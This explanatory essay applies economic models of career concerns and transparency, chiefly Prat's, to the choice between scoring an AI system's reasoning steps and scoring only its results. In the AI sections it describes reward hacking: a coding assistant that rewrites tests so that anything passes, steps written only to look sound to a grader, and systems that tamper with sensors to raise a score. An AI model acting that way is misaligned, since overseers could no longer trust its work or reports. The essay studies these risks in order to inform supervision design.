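# Observing Actions or Consequences: Career-Concern Models and the Choice Between Process-Based and Outcome-Based Supervision of AI

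## What a supervisor can observe, and why seeing more might hurt

Someone training or judging an artificial intelligence (AI) system can score the intermediate steps of its work, which is called process-based supervision, or only the final result, which is called outcome-based supervision. Shareholders, voters and patients have long faced the same choice, because they hand decisions to people who know more than they do and must settle how closely to watch them. Economists have studied the problem since the 1970s, and some of their models imply that watching an expert's decisions as well as the results can make the decisions worse.

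Suppose a fund manager has studied the accounts of an unfashionable shipping company and concluded that its shares are underpriced. His investors are the *principal*, the party who delegates a decision and judges it, and he is the *agent*, the party who makes it. His conclusion is a *private signal*, meaning information about the right decision that the agent has and the principal lacks. If the investors see only the fund's return at the end of the year, he should buy the shares, because using what he knows gives him the best chance of a good return. But if they see every trade and have a firm idea of what a clever manager would buy this year, and it isn't shipping, he may buy what they expect instead. This is *conformism*, which means choosing what people expect an able agent to choose, whatever one's private signal. *Career concerns* are enough to cause it, even in an agent who is neither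 lazy nor dishonest. An agent has career concerns when he wants others to believe he is able because his future pay or employment depends on that belief.

Evidence from real funds hints at this. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, cites a 1992 comparison by Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny of the share portfolios of American mutual funds and pension funds. The pension funds did worse, even though professionals with large stakes oversee them, while mutual funds belong to many small savers. The small savers typically choose a fund by its yearly returns, whereas the professionals also talk to the managers, who explain their strategy. Prat claims only that the pattern is consistent with his model. That seems about right, since the funds differ in their clients as well as in what the clients see.

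A more familiar reason for a fund to keep its trades secret is that competitors might copy or anticipate them, and this concern still drives policy. Writing for the American fund industry's trade body, Fang and Nagler (2026) objected in *Millions of Investors Could Feel Unintended Consequences of Upcoming SEC Reporting Rules* to a 2024 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule that would have made public disclosure of holdings monthly instead of quarterly. According to Sidley's *Investment Funds Update* (2026), the SEC has since proposed going back to quarterly disclosure because outsiders could work out a fund's strategy and trade against it. Prat sets this "third-party rationale" aside and looks for an agency rationale, a harm that arises between principal and agent even if no one else sees the trades.

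### Consequence, action and reasoning

A supervisor can observe the *consequence* of a decision, the *action* the agent took, or the *reasoning* behind it. For the fund manager, the consequence is the fund's return for the year, the action is his purchases and sales, and the reasoning is what he might set out in a memo before he trades. *Consequence transparency* means that the principal sees the consequence, and *action transparency* means that she sees the action.

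Prat's model covers only consequences and actions. Reasoning is harder to classify, because a memo records why the manager acted, but writing it is also an action he takes with a reader in mind. The distinction between reasoning and action is already unclear for the pension funds, whose clients heard managers explain a strategy that Prat counts as an action. A language model's counterpart to the memo is its *chain of thought*, the text in which it reasons before it answers or acts. A programmer who asks a coding assistant to fix a bug can check whether the program now runs, read the changes to the code, or read the chain of thought that preceded them.

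The principal observes agents partly to get better decisions from them now, which economists call *discipline*. She also wants to learn which agents are able, so that she can keep the good ones and replace the bad ones, which is called *sorting*. Observing more can improve one without improving the other.

### When more information never hurts

*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) gives the classic argument for watching closely. In its model, an agent chooses how hard to work and dislikes effort. The principal cannot see his effort, only a payoff that depends partly on effort and partly on luck. Because the agent also dislikes risk, she would like to protect his pay from luck, but if his pay doesn't depend on the payoff, he has no reason to work.

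In one of Holmstrom's examples, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine runs, on average, before it breaks down. With Holmstrom's numbers, an owner who could see the effort would pay a flat 1/4 and ask for an effort of 1. An owner who sees only the running time x does best to pay (1/4 + x/2)². The repairman then earns 1/16 if the machine breaks at once, and his effort falls to 1/2. If both of them also learn which component failed, the owner can pay more for the same running time when the fault lay in a part outside the repairman's control, and any given level of effort becomes cheaper to obtain.

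The general result is simple to state. Write a for the action, x for the payoff and y for the extra signal. The signal is uninformative if the joint density of x and y factors as

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x; a),

which means that someone who knows the payoff learns nothing further about the action from y. In every other case, Holmstrom proved, some contract that uses y leaves both parties strictly better off than the best contract that ignores it. This holds however noisy y is, provided that it costs nothing to obtain and use. A small adjustment of pay in response to y adds almost no risk at the margin, and it sharpens the incentive. That the information cannot *hurt* is the easier half of the matter, because a principal who has no use for y can write the contract she would have written without it.

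Economists call this the informativeness principle. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), a popular account of the work behind that year's economics prize, credits Steven Shavell with an independent proof and illustrates the principle with executive pay. A manager's pay should depend partly on the share prices of other firms in her industry, even though she can't influence them, because they help distinguish the results of her work from luck.

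The result has limits. Holmstrom noted that an informative signal may bring no gain if the principal has restricted herself to a simple class of contracts. His proof also relies on the first-order approach, a mathematical shortcut that checks only that the agent would not gain from small changes in effort. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2018) derive a condition for cases where the shortcut fails. Neither limit weakens the result much. The assumption that matters for the fund manager is that the principal can fix in advance how pay will depend on everything she sees.

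### When the only reward is a good opinion

Many agents have no such contract. In *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), Holmstrom studied a manager who is paid in advance and works only because today's output will affect tomorrow's wage. Output is the sum of talent, effort and luck. Neither the manager nor the market knows his talent, and the market pays him what it expects him to produce. He therefore has a reason to work harder, so that he looks more talented. The market anticipates this and subtracts the effort it expects from his output when it estimates his talent, so it isn't misled. He still has to work, because working less than expected would make him look less talented than he is.

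Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, give the two-period version. With talent and luck normally distributed, the manager works up to the point where the cost of a little more effort equals

δ · σ²(talent) / [σ²(talent) + σ²(luck)],

where δ is the weight he puts on the future and each σ² is a variance, a measure of uncertainty. Two kinds of information now pull in opposite directions. A more accurate measure of output shrinks the variance of luck and raises effort. Better information about talent, obtained beforehand, lowers it. If δ is 1 and the two variances are equal, the expression is 1/2. If the market already knows enough about the manager to cut the variance of talent to a third of that of luck, it falls to 1/4. A manager whose talent everybody knows has nothing to prove.

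Dewatripont and colleagues also give an example with an exam. A student's grade is her talent plus her effort. Her talent is 0, 1 or 5 with equal probability, and she does not know which. Her effort is 0 or 1, and the disutility of working is between 1/3 and 2/3. Her reward equals employers' estimate of her talent. Suppose first that employers see the exact grade. Working helps only if her talent is 0, when it lifts her grade to 1 and lets her pass for someone of talent 1. Her expected gain is therefore 1/3, which is less than the disutility, so she does not work.

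Now suppose the school reports only a pass, for a grade of at least 1, or a fail. If employers expect students to work, they expect everyone to pass, so a pass is worth the average talent, 2. A student who slacks fails one time in three, and employers then put her talent at 0, so her expected reward drops to 4/3. The loss of 2/3 exceeds the cost of working, so she works. Students therefore put in more effort when employers know less about each of them.

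The reassuring result breaks down because it relies on a contract in which the principal can promise in advance to ignore a piece of information, or to use it only in the way that gives the best incentives. An employer who pays according to her opinion of someone's ability has made no such promise. Once she has seen the grade, she can hardly ignore it, so her only option is to arrange not to see it. Prat cites work by Gibbons and Murphy showing that career concerns remain strong even under contracts that reward results, and he takes the lack of long-term contracts to be the crucial assumption.

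In both of these examples, the principal learns more about the agent but gets less effort, so sorting improves and discipline suffers. The manager with the shipping shares instead fails to use information he already has, which is not a problem of effort. In Prat's model, this can harm both discipline and sorting.

### Scoring an AI system's work

Training scores an AI system's behaviour and changes the system so that behaviour which scored well becomes more likely. The system has no salary or reputation to protect, but the designer chooses what the score depends on, much as the principal chooses what to observe.

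A pupil who simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the two sixes gets the right answer by an invalid method. Outcome-based supervision gives full marks, and training on such marks would encourage more striking out of digits. Process-based supervision marks the step as wrong. Since people cannot grade millions of steps by hand, developers can use a *process reward model*, a second model that scores each step of a solution. These scores can be used to rank solutions or to train the system that writes them. A good process reward model would give the pupil's cancellation a low score, regardless of how it scored the answer.

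*Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way the designer would reject if he understood it. A coding assistant scored on the share of tests its program passes can repair the program, or it can rewrite the tests so that anything passes. Crude measures can misdirect people too. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences says that teachers whose salaries depend on test scores may neglect creativity and independent thinking, which are harder to measure. Step scores can also be hacked, since a system can learn to write steps that only look sound to the grader.

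Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun made a general case for supervising process in a 2022 essay for Ought, an organisation that was then building an AI research assistant called Elicit. They define a process-based system as one that breaks a task into parts a person can understand, where the reasoning in each part is supervised directly. An outcome-based system is optimised as a whole for its final results, and its parts need not mean anything on their own. They expected most real systems to fall somewhere between the two. One of their examples is a business adviser that recommends trades, product launches and hires. Its designers could train it on the returns that followed, which would favour decisions that look good in hindsight. They could instead train it to imitate decisions that look good to a human supervisor in foresight, and give the supervisor AI tools to examine each proposal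 thoroughly.

Their first argument is that many important tasks have no results to train on. Nobody can wait thirty years to score a thirty-year forecast, and much of public policy and AI safety research has the same problem. Results are plentiful for short tasks such as keeping people watching videos, so a field that trained only on results would produce systems that are good at short tasks and poor at long ones. Stuhlmüller and Byun propose dividing a long task into short pieces that make sense by themselves. To find out whether iron supplements are worth taking, for instance, one can sharpen the question, search for papers, check each for relevance, a randomised design and risk of bias, and then combine the findings of those that remain. People can demonstrate and judge each piece without knowing the final answer.

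The other argument is about gaming. Designers cannot write down everything they care about, so they train on a proxy, which does not fully distinguish what is good from what seems good. As systems become more capable, more effort goes into raising the measured number. Ought expects that systems will eventually tamper with sensors or corrupt institutions if that is the easier way to raise it. A system whose every part does a job that people understand would leave less room for such gaming.

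The essay acknowledges that end-to-end training on a single measure can almost always improve a system by that measure, and that it had already displaced more structured designs in computer vision and language processing. Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped that a process-based system might itself reject changes that blur the roles of its parts. One reader replied that the people running such a system would be under strong pressure to optimise for results, and asked why they would ever build in that restraint. This objection concerns whether process-based systems will win out over end-to-end training, and doesn't weaken the two arguments for wanting them.

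A different difficulty concerns the arguments themselves. Suppose the business adviser concludes from a mass of company accounts that the shipping shares are cheap. The supervisor has not read the accounts, so before the result is known the recommendation looks eccentric to her. She gives it a low score, and training makes such recommendations rarer. If her tools lead her to the relevant pages, the adviser's information is no longer private and the problem goes away. Otherwise, only the result could show that the adviser was right, and Ought recommends supervising process above all where results come late or never. In Prat's model, that is where an agent whose actions are observed has the most to gain by conforming. Yet scoring by results alone would also have rewarded the pupil who struck out the sixes. When does scoring the steps make a system discard what it knows?

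## Prat's model of experts whose actions are observed

In Prat's model, whether a principal should watch a human expert's actions depends on what the expert's private signal would reveal about his ability. Able experts receive some signals more often than less able experts do. If one possible signal is much stronger evidence of ability than the other, an expert whose actions are watched acts as if he had received it. If the difference is small, he acts on the signal he actually received, and the principal gains by watching him.

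### States, signals and types

In a 2004 version of Prat's paper, an investor's fund manager must choose between two portfolios, one of large, established companies (blue chips) and one of small technology firms. The state of the world x is 1 if the technology shares will do better and 0 if the blue chips will. The probability that x = 1 is p. The manager's action a is 1 if he buys technology and 0 if he buys blue chips. The consequence u is 1 (a success) if a = x and 0 otherwise. Before he chooses, his research gives him a private signal y, which is 1 if it points to technology and 0 if it points to blue chips.

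The signal can be wrong, and a good manager (type g) gets a wrong one less often than a bad manager (type b). The probability that he is good is γ, and neither he nor the investor knows his type. Write q₁g for the probability that a good manager gets y = 1 when x = 1, which is a hit, and q₀g for the probability that he gets y = 1 when x = 0, which is a false alarm. The same probabilities for a bad manager are q₁b and q₀b. Prat assumes that

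0 < q₀g < q₀b < q₁b < q₁g < 1,

so a good manager has more hits and fewer false alarms, and even a bad manager's signal is worth something.

It is convenient to write q₁ = γq₁g + (1 − γ)q₁b for the average hit rate and q₀ = γq₀g + (1 − γ)q₀b for the average rate of false alarms. Prat's other assumption is that the signal is *decision-relevant*:

p·q₁ + (1 − p)(1 − q₀) > max(p, 1 − p).

The left side is the success rate of a manager who follows his signal, and the right side is that of one who always buys the portfolio that is more likely to win. Without this assumption, the investor would want him to ignore his research anyway.

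The manager exerts no effort and has no preference between the portfolios. His payoff is the investor's belief π, the probability she assigns to his being good after she has made her observations. Prat's 2002 working paper derives this payoff from two situations. In one, voters decide whether to keep a politician or replace him with a challenger, whose chance of being good they learn only at the end of the politician's term. If that chance is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the politician's probability of keeping his job equals the probability voters assign to his being good. In the other, three firms bid for a worker, and the winning wage rises linearly with their belief that he is good.

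The investor's payoff is u + v(π), where u stands for discipline and v(π) for sorting. Prat takes v to be convex (its graph curves upward) because the investor can keep a manager who turns out well and replace one who turns out badly. She therefore gains, or at least doesn't lose, when her belief moves away from its starting point in either direction.

Prat then compares two regimes. With *concealed action*, the investor sees only whether the manager succeeded. With *revealed action*, she also sees what he bought, and can work out from the two which state he faced. Concealment makes sense only if she cannot deduce the purchase another way. With two portfolios, an investor who followed share prices could deduce it from the fund's return. Prat points out that with three or more assets she generally cannot, and real funds hold hundreds.

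An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour and beliefs in which the manager does what is best for him given how the investor will judge him, and she judges him correctly given what he does. In a *separating equilibrium*, his action reveals his signal. "Honest play" below means the useful kind of separating equilibrium, in which his action matches his signal (a = y). In a *pooling equilibrium*, he acts the same way whatever his signal, so his action reveals nothing.

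### An example where ability shows in only one state

In Prat's example, both states are equally likely and so are both types. A bad manager's signal is a coin toss. A good manager always recognises x = 1, but when x = 0 his signal is also a coin toss. In symbols, γ, p, q₀g, q₀b and q₁b are all 1/2, and q₁g is 1. These values break some of the strict inequalities above, but Prat notes that slightly different numbers would satisfy them and lead to similar conclusions. In the 2002 version, Prat describes x = 0 as business as usual and x = 1 as a structural change that only good agents can spot.

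Take eighty managers, half of them good, and let each state arise for half of each group. They then fall into these cases:

| State and signal | Good managers | Bad managers | Share who are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology wins, y = 1 | 20 | 10 | 2/3 |
| Technology wins, y = 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Blue chips win, y = 1 | 10 | 10 | 1/2 |
| Blue chips win, y = 0 | 10 | 10 | 1/2 |

If the investor sees purchases and expects honest play, her beliefs are the shares in the last column. When technology wins, her belief is 2/3 for a manager who bought technology and 0 for one who bought blue chips. When blue chips win, it is 1/2 whichever portfolio he bought.

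Blue chips win for twenty of the thirty managers with y = 0, so a manager with that signal should buy blue chips. If he does, he can expect a belief of (1/3 × 0) + (2/3 × 1/2) = 1/3. If he buys technology instead, he can expect (1/3 × 2/3) + (2/3 × 1/2) = 5/9. Buying technology improves his expected reputation even though it halves his chance of success, from 2/3 to 1/3. He can see this without working out the odds, because having bought technology brings him 2/3 instead of 0 if technology wins, and he gets 1/2 either way if blue chips win.

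Honest play therefore cannot be an equilibrium. In one equilibrium, every manager buys technology. The investor then learns nothing from the purchase or its success, because neither depends on the manager's research. Her belief stays at 1/2, so on average no manager gains by the pretence. A manager who bought blue chips instead would not gain either, as long as the investor thinks such a manager is no more likely than average to be good. In another equilibrium, every manager buys blue chips. The investor is indifferent between the two equilibria, since in both the managers succeed half the time and she learns nothing.

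In this example, managers are under pressure to choose the exciting portfolio, so conformism need not mean caution. The direction of the pressure depends on what the investor thinks an able manager would have noticed. The manager with the shipping shares is like someone with y = 0. He may well be right, but being right about shipping would not set him apart as able.

When purchases are concealed, the same managers behave honestly. If all eighty follow their signals, fifty succeed, and thirty of those are good, so a manager who succeeds is believed to be good with probability 3/5. Of the thirty who fail, ten are good, so the probability after a failure is 1/3. A manager now wants only to succeed. Following his signal gives him a 2/3 chance of success if y = 0 and a 3/5 chance if y = 1, and in both cases the other portfolio would be less likely to succeed. The overall success rate is 50/80,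 or 5/8.

The manuscript of the 2005 article that Prat put online gives the belief after failure as 2/5, but Bayes' rule gives 1/3. The manuscript itself states that the agent's expected belief must equal the prior, which is 1/2 here. Beliefs of 3/5 after success and 1/3 after failure meet this condition, because (5/8 × 3/5) + (3/8 × 1/3) = 1/2. With 2/5 in place of 1/3, the average would be 21/40. The error doesn't affect the argument, which requires only that the belief be lower after failure than after success.

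Revealing the action thus lowers the success rate from 5/8 to 1/2 and leaves the investor knowing less about her manager. Both losses occur because the manager, when the action is revealed, no longer behaves in the way that would have made it informative.

### How flattering is too flattering?

Suppose for a moment that the investor could look directly at the manager's signal. Fifty of the eighty managers have y = 1, and thirty of those are good, so she would believe 3/5. Thirty have y = 0, and only ten of those are good, so she would believe 1/3. Prat calls y = 1 the *smart* realisation of the signal, meaning the one that is better news about the agent. In general y = 1 is smart if and only if

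(q₀b − q₀g) / (q₁g − q₁b) < p / (1 − p).

The numerator of R, the fraction on the left, is how much better good managers are than bad ones at avoiding false alarms. The denominator is how much better they are at scoring hits. If the two states are equally likely, y = 1 is smart whenever ability helps more in recognising x = 1 than in recognising x = 0. In the example, R is 0 because ability doesn't help when x = 0.

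One realisation is almost always smarter than the other, so this alone cannot be what ruins honest play. Consider what a manager with the less flattering signal, y = 0, stands to gain and lose by buying technology when the investor expects honesty. If technology wins, she takes him for someone who saw it coming. If blue chips win, she takes him for someone whose research raised a false alarm. Write π(a, x) for her belief after action a in state x. Pretending improves his reputation by G = π(1,1) − π(0,1) if technology wins, and damages it by L = π(0,0) − π(1,0) if blue chips win. If r is the probability that technology wins, given his signal, he stays honest as long as

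r · G ≤ (1 − r) · L.

The left side is his expected gain from pretending and the right side his expected loss. Putting in the beliefs from Bayes' rule and cancelling common terms gives

p · (q₁g − q₁b) / q₁ ≤ (1 − p) · (q₀b − q₀g) / q₀.

In the example, the right side is zero. Good managers are no better than bad ones when x = 0, so a manager who wrongly buys technology looks no worse than one who rightly buys blue chips, and nothing deters him from buying technology.

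Rearranged, this inequality is the left half of the paper's condition (4):

(p / (1 − p)) · (q₀ / q₁) ≤ R ≤ (p / (1 − p)) · ((1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)).

The right half imposes the same requirement in the opposite case, where y = 0 is smart and a manager with y = 1 might want to hide it. Since q₀ is smaller than q₁, the lower bound lies below p/(1 − p), the point at which both realisations are equally good news, and the upper bound lies above it. Between the bounds, one realisation may be better news than the other, but not by enough to make pretending worthwhile. Below the lower bound, y = 1 is "too smart", as Prat puts it in the 2004 version, for managers to act honestly, and above the upper bound the same is true of y = 0.

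The example shows how wide the band can be. Let good managers have some skill when x = 0, so that their rate of false alarms there is e instead of 1/2, and leave everything else alone. Then R = 1 − 2e, the average hit rate is 3/4, and the average rate of false alarms is (1 + 2e)/4. The upper bound always holds, and the lower bound requires

(1 + 2e)/3 ≤ 1 − 2e, which means e ≤ 1/4.

At e = 1/4, a manager with y = 0 expects the investor's belief that he is good to average 3/7 whichever portfolio he buys, so he gains nothing by going against his signal. Honesty therefore doesn't require ability to help equally in both states. A good manager who never misses a technology boom can wrongly predict one in a quarter of the cases where none occurs, and the investor can still observe his portfolio without harm.

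### When to reveal the action

The first of Prat's four general propositions is that an honest equilibrium always exists when the investor cannot see the action. If managers are honest, good ones succeed more often, so success raises the investor's belief that the manager is good and failure lowers it. Each manager therefore wants the best chance of success, which comes from following the signal because the signal is decision-relevant.

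Proposition 2 shows that, under revealed action, an honest equilibrium exists if and only if condition (4) holds. If the condition fails, the manager's action cannot convey anything about his signal in equilibrium. This rules out even partial honesty, in which some managers with y = 0 buy technology while others admit what they found. Prat explains why in the 2002 version. When more of the technology buyers are pretenders, a failed purchase of technology counts less against each of them, because the investor cannot tell whose research went wrong and who was only imitating. The temptation to pretend is therefore weakest when nobody else does, so if managers would pretend even then, a partly honest equilibrium cannot exist either.

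By Proposition 3, the principal should reveal the action if condition (4) holds, because the agent then decides exactly as he would if unobserved and she learns more about him. If the condition fails, she should conceal the action. The best result she could get by revealing it is that every agent chooses whatever suits the likelier state, which gives worse decisions and no information about who is able.

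The change at the boundary is abrupt. In the modified example with e = 1/4, honest managers succeed 11/16 of the time, or about 69%. If e rises slightly above 1/4, managers stop acting honestly and the success rate falls to 1/2, although their research is almost as good as before. A principal therefore could not rely on a gradual decline to warn her that she was watching too closely.

These comparisons use the best equilibrium under each regime. Pooling equilibria always exist, even when the action is concealed. If the investor expects managers to ignore their research, she learns nothing from success, so the managers have no reason to use that research. Prat therefore proves that concealment always makes honesty possible and that revelation sometimes makes it impossible, not that concealment makes agents honest. The weaker claim seems enough for his purpose, since a principal would try to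 encourage an honest equilibrium.

The assumption that the manager knows nothing about his own ability matters more. In the 2002 version, Prat revisits the original example but lets each manager know his type. This creates a new equilibrium in which good managers follow their signals, while bad ones buy technology about 92% of the time regardless of theirs. Bad managers' signals are no better than coin tosses, so their pretence doesn't reduce the investor's chance of success today, and the overall success rate returns to 5/8. If each manager gets only a hint about his type, and the hint is right less than about 65% of the time, every equilibrium is uninformative, as before. Prat later wrote that self-knowledge weakens the incentive to conform but leaves the main results standing. That seems fair for weak hints, but with full self-knowledge the harm to decisions in his own example disappears.

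Other simplifications matter less. Prat extends part of the analysis to any finite number of states, signals and actions. He calls one signal uniformly smarter than another if it is better news about the agent in its least favourable state than the other is in its most favourable state. If any signal is uniformly smarter than another, no honest equilibrium exists when the principal sees both action and consequence. But he cannot rule out partly honest equilibria in this setting, so the result does not settle whether she should observe the action. He also reports that revealing the action more often never helps sustain honest play, even if the agent's payoff rises nonlinearly with the principal's belief.

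Prat's agent only has to choose an action. In *Motivating Careerists* (2020), the agent must also carry out the reform he chooses, and full transparency may worsen his choice but make him work harder on the reform. In *Anonymous Accountability* (2026), the audience always sees what experts do, but its knowledge of the private inducements attached to their actions varies.

### Fear of failure

So far the principal has always seen the consequence, but often she can't see it in time, or at all. Prat's example is a health system reform, whose main provisions are public at once but whose effects take years to appear. He therefore lets the principal see the consequence with probability ρᵤ and, independently, the action with probability ρₐ, and asks when honest play is still an equilibrium.

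According to Proposition 4, for each value of ρᵤ there is a threshold for ρₐ, and honest play is an equilibrium if and only if ρₐ is at or below it. The threshold never falls as ρᵤ rises, so a principal who sees consequences more often can see actions at least as often without ruling out honest play. In Prat's words, "Conformism is deterred only by the fear of failure." A manager who pretends to have had the smart signal is likely to fail, but this hurts him only if the investor finds out. If she never sees consequences, the threshold is zero, as Prat notes in the 2002 version, so any chance that she will see the action rules out honest play.

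The modified example shows the size of the effect. The following calculation applies Prat's formula, though it does not appear in his papers. Good managers raise a false alarm 20% of the time when x = 0, so e = 0.2. Because this is below 1/4, managers remain honest if the investor sees everything. Suppose that she always sees the action, and consider again a manager with y = 0.

- If he is honest, he can expect a belief of 4/9, whether or not she sees the consequence.
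- If he buys technology and she sees the consequence, he gets 2/3 with probability 5/18 and 2/7 with probability 13/18. This averages 74/189, so pretending costs him 4/9 − 74/189 = 10/189.
- If he buys technology and she doesn't see the consequence, she believes 6/11. Pretending gains him 6/11 − 4/9 = 10/99.

He stays honest if the expected cost is at least as large as the expected gain:

ρᵤ · 10/189 ≥ (1 − ρᵤ) · 10/99, which means ρᵤ ≥ 189/288 = 21/32.

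The investor must therefore see the consequence at least 21/32 of the time, or about 66%. The requirement is high because the expert gains nearly twice as much from pretending when she misses the consequence as he loses when she sees it.

If she sees consequences less often than that, she can still protect honesty by looking at fewer actions. Pretending also costs the manager something when she sees the consequence but not the action, because he is more likely to fail. That cost is 40/189 here, which gives the following limits (again by applying Prat's formula):

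| How often she sees the consequence | How often she can see the action without ruining honest play |
|---|---|
| Never | Never |
| 1/4 of the time | Up to 11/24 of the time (46%) |
| 1/2 of the time | Up to 22/27 of the time (81%) |
| 21/32 of the time or more | Always |

In the original example, managers stop acting honestly if the investor always sees both the purchase and its consequence. By the same formula, if she always sees the consequence but inspects purchases at random, managers still act honestly as long as she inspects no more than 2/7 of them, or about 29%. She would keep the success rate of 5/8 and learn more about her managers than she would from returns alone. This requires that the managers cannot tell which purchases she will inspect and that they trust her not to inspect more often.

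Prat considers only honest play and complete pooling in this analysis. He has no example of a partly honest equilibrium beyond the threshold, but cannot rule one out. He therefore uses Proposition 4 to draw conclusions about the quality of decisions, not about sorting.

The model gives no reason to hide consequences. In the 2004 version, Prat stresses that information about consequences helps the principal directly and also lets her see more actions safely. He was writing after a series of corporate scandals over distorted profit reports. Profit is a consequence, so he says his results do not support accounting choices that make it harder to measure.

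For governments, Prat infers that a decision should not become public before people can begin to judge its results. He cites a survey by Maurice Frankel in which all of the thirty or more countries with open-government codes allowed some secrecy while a decision was in progress. Sweden, which had the oldest such law, released working papers and internal recommendations only after the government had carried out the decision. In the 2002 version, Prat applies the same reasoning to the Council of the European Union, which then met behind closed doors while national legislatures mostly sat in public. Citizens find it harder to judge the effects of competition policy or farm subsidies than those of schools and pensions, so on his account the Council had more reason to keep its debates private. These arrangements fit Proposition 4 but are weak evidence for it, because officials who wanted to avoid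 criticism would have chosen much the same rules.

### The commitment problem

Suppose that condition (4) fails and the investor has promised not to look at her manager's purchases. He believes her, follows his signal and reports his return. She now has a reason to look, because his decision is already made and seeing the purchase can only improve her judgement of him. In the original example, she believes after a success that he is good with probability 3/5. If she looks at the purchase, this becomes 2/3 if he bought technology and 1/2 if he bought blue chips. After a failure the probability is 1/3, and looking changes it to 1/2 or 0, depending on the purchase. Because looking separates good managers from bad ones more sharply, it helps her decide whom to keep.

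Combining the example with Prat's voting version shows what is at stake, though this calculation is also not his own. Let the principal choose at the end of the period between the present agent and a challenger whose chance of being good is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If her belief in the present agent is π and she keeps whichever of the two looks better, the agent she ends up with is good with probability (1 + π²)/2 on average. The results are:

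| What the principal does | Success now | Chance that her next agent is good |
|---|---|---|
| Promises not to look, and keeps the promise | 62.5% | 63.3% |
| Promises not to look, and looks afterwards | 62.5% | 64.6% |
| Announces that she will look | 50% | 62.5% |

Breaking the promise not to look gives the principal the best result, but only if the agent doesn't expect it. If he does, he behaves as though she had announced that she would look, and she gets the worst result on both measures. Looking afterwards raises her chance of a good agent by only about one percentage point here, while the loss of trust lowers the success rate by 12.5 points. But she always gains by looking, and by then the loss no longer depends on what she does.

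Prat describes this as a fundamental tension between what is best before the agent acts and what is best afterwards. The tension is strongest when one signal realisation is much smarter than the other. Learning which one the agent saw would then tell the principal a great deal about him, so she has the most to gain from looking and he has the strongest reason to hide an unflattering realisation. A formal result in the 2002 version confirms that as one realisation becomes smarter, the principal gains more from a promise not to look and also more from breaking it. If the realisations are close enough in smartness for condition (4) to hold, she doesn't need the promise.

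Unlike Holmstrom's principal, Prat's cannot bind herself by contract, and Prat doesn't model how she might make her promise credible. She needs some arrangement that keeps the information from reaching her or makes it hard for her to get. The legal rules he mentions are of this kind. In the United States, executive privilege lets the president withhold information from Congress, the courts and the public. The Supreme Court recognised the privilege as valid in 1974, in the case that arose from the Watergate scandal, reasoning that people who expect their remarks to become public "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances". An adviser who relied on a president's personal assurance would also have to trust every later president, since any of them might find the old memos useful.

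## Models in which the result weakens or reverses

In Prat's model, a fund manager works alone, his research takes no effort, the two ways of choosing the wrong portfolio are equally bad for him, and the market eventually shows whether he was right, whatever he buys. Other economists have changed these assumptions. Some of their changes make it safer to observe an agent's actions, and some make it harmful to observe the consequences, which there is no reason to hide in Prat's model.

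### When one mistake costs more than the other

An expert whose results are visible has a reason to choose whatever is most likely to prove right. Fox and Van Weelden (2012) point out in *Costly transparency* that this can hurt the principal if one kind of mistake is worse for her than the other. The following case illustrates the mechanism but is not from their paper.

A city's inspectors recommend either closing a bridge or keeping it open. One bridge in five is unsafe. Half of the inspectors are good and always recognise an unsafe bridge, while the rest cannot tell. Unlike Prat's managers, each inspector knows which kind he is. The city loses 10 if an unsafe bridge stays open and 1 if a safe one is closed.

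Suppose the city sees only the recommendations. Good inspectors recommend closing one bridge in five, so a poor inspector protects his reputation by also recommending closure for one in five, chosen at random. If poor inspectors recommended closure less often, recommending it would be a sign of skill, and they would want to do it more.

Now suppose the city later learns which bridges were unsafe. A random closure is wrong four times in five, and a mistake exposes the inspector as a poor one. If he closes a bridge, he has a 1/5 chance of convincing the city that he is good, so he can expect a belief of 0.2. If he keeps it open, he has a 4/5 chance of being right and looking average, so he can expect 0.4. He therefore keeps every bridge open. For a hundred bridges that poor inspectors visit, the results are:

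| What the city sees | Unsafe bridges left open | Safe bridges closed | Correct decisions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations only | 16 | 16 | 68 | 176 |
| Recommendations and consequences | 20 | 0 | 80 | 200 |

The poor inspectors are right more often but cost the city more. Neither policy is good, since an inspector who knows nothing should close every bridge, at a cost of 80. But his reputation depends on whether he was right, and both mistakes hurt it equally. In return for the extra cost, seeing consequences lets the city tell good inspectors from poor ones at every unsafe bridge, which it cannot do from recommendations alone. If it can easily replace poor inspectors, this may be worth more than the 24 it loses.

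Fox and Van Weelden also find that a principal who is sufficiently sure of the state beforehand should never see both the action and its consequence, because seeing one of them alone is always better. Prat's model excludes many such cases, because he assumes that the agent's signal is strong enough to change which state is more likely. When one mistake does more harm than the other, weaker signals matter too. For example, a 30% chance that a bridge will collapse is a good reason to close it, even though it will probably stand.

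### When the agent also has to work

Making actions visible can discourage people from becoming informed. If research took effort, the managers in Prat's example would have no reason to do any, because they all buy technology. But *Transparency, Career Concerns, and Incentives for Acquiring Expertise* (Bar-Isaac, 2012) shows that visible actions can also encourage people to become informed. In its model, the agent's knowledge depends on both his ability and his effort. When the principal sees which project the agent chooses, the agent leans toward certain kinds of project, so his reason to do research depends on how much research matters for those kinds.

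Suppose a manager chooses a sector and then particular shares within it. To use illustrative numbers, careful research raises his chance of beating the market from 40% to 70% among small technology firms, but only from 50% to 55% among blue chips. If having a visible portfolio pushes him toward technology, research gains him 30 percentage points, and he may do more of it than he would if his portfolio were hidden. If it pushes him toward blue chips, research gains him only 5 points, and he may not bother. Visibility distorts his choice of sector in both cases, but in technology he may make up for some of the damage by choosing shares more carefully.

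Effort can also come after the decision. In *Motivating Careerists*, which Liqun Liu revised in May 2026, an official privately knows whether a reform is sound. He decides whether to launch it and, if he does, how hard to work on it. A sound reform succeeds with a probability equal to his effort, and an unsound one always fails. His reputation depends on whether he seems to share the principal's aims, not on his ability. Some officials share those aims, while others dislike any reform. The principal always sees whether he launches the reform, but she may or may not see its result and his effort.

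Let a success be worth 1 to her, a failure −1 and no reform 0. Half of all reforms are sound, and half of all officials share her aims. Keeping his post is worth 5 to an official, and an effort of e costs him 4e². With these numbers, Liu's formulas give the following outcomes:

| What the principal sees | Who launches reforms | Effort on a sound reform | Her average payoff from policy |
|---|---|---|---|
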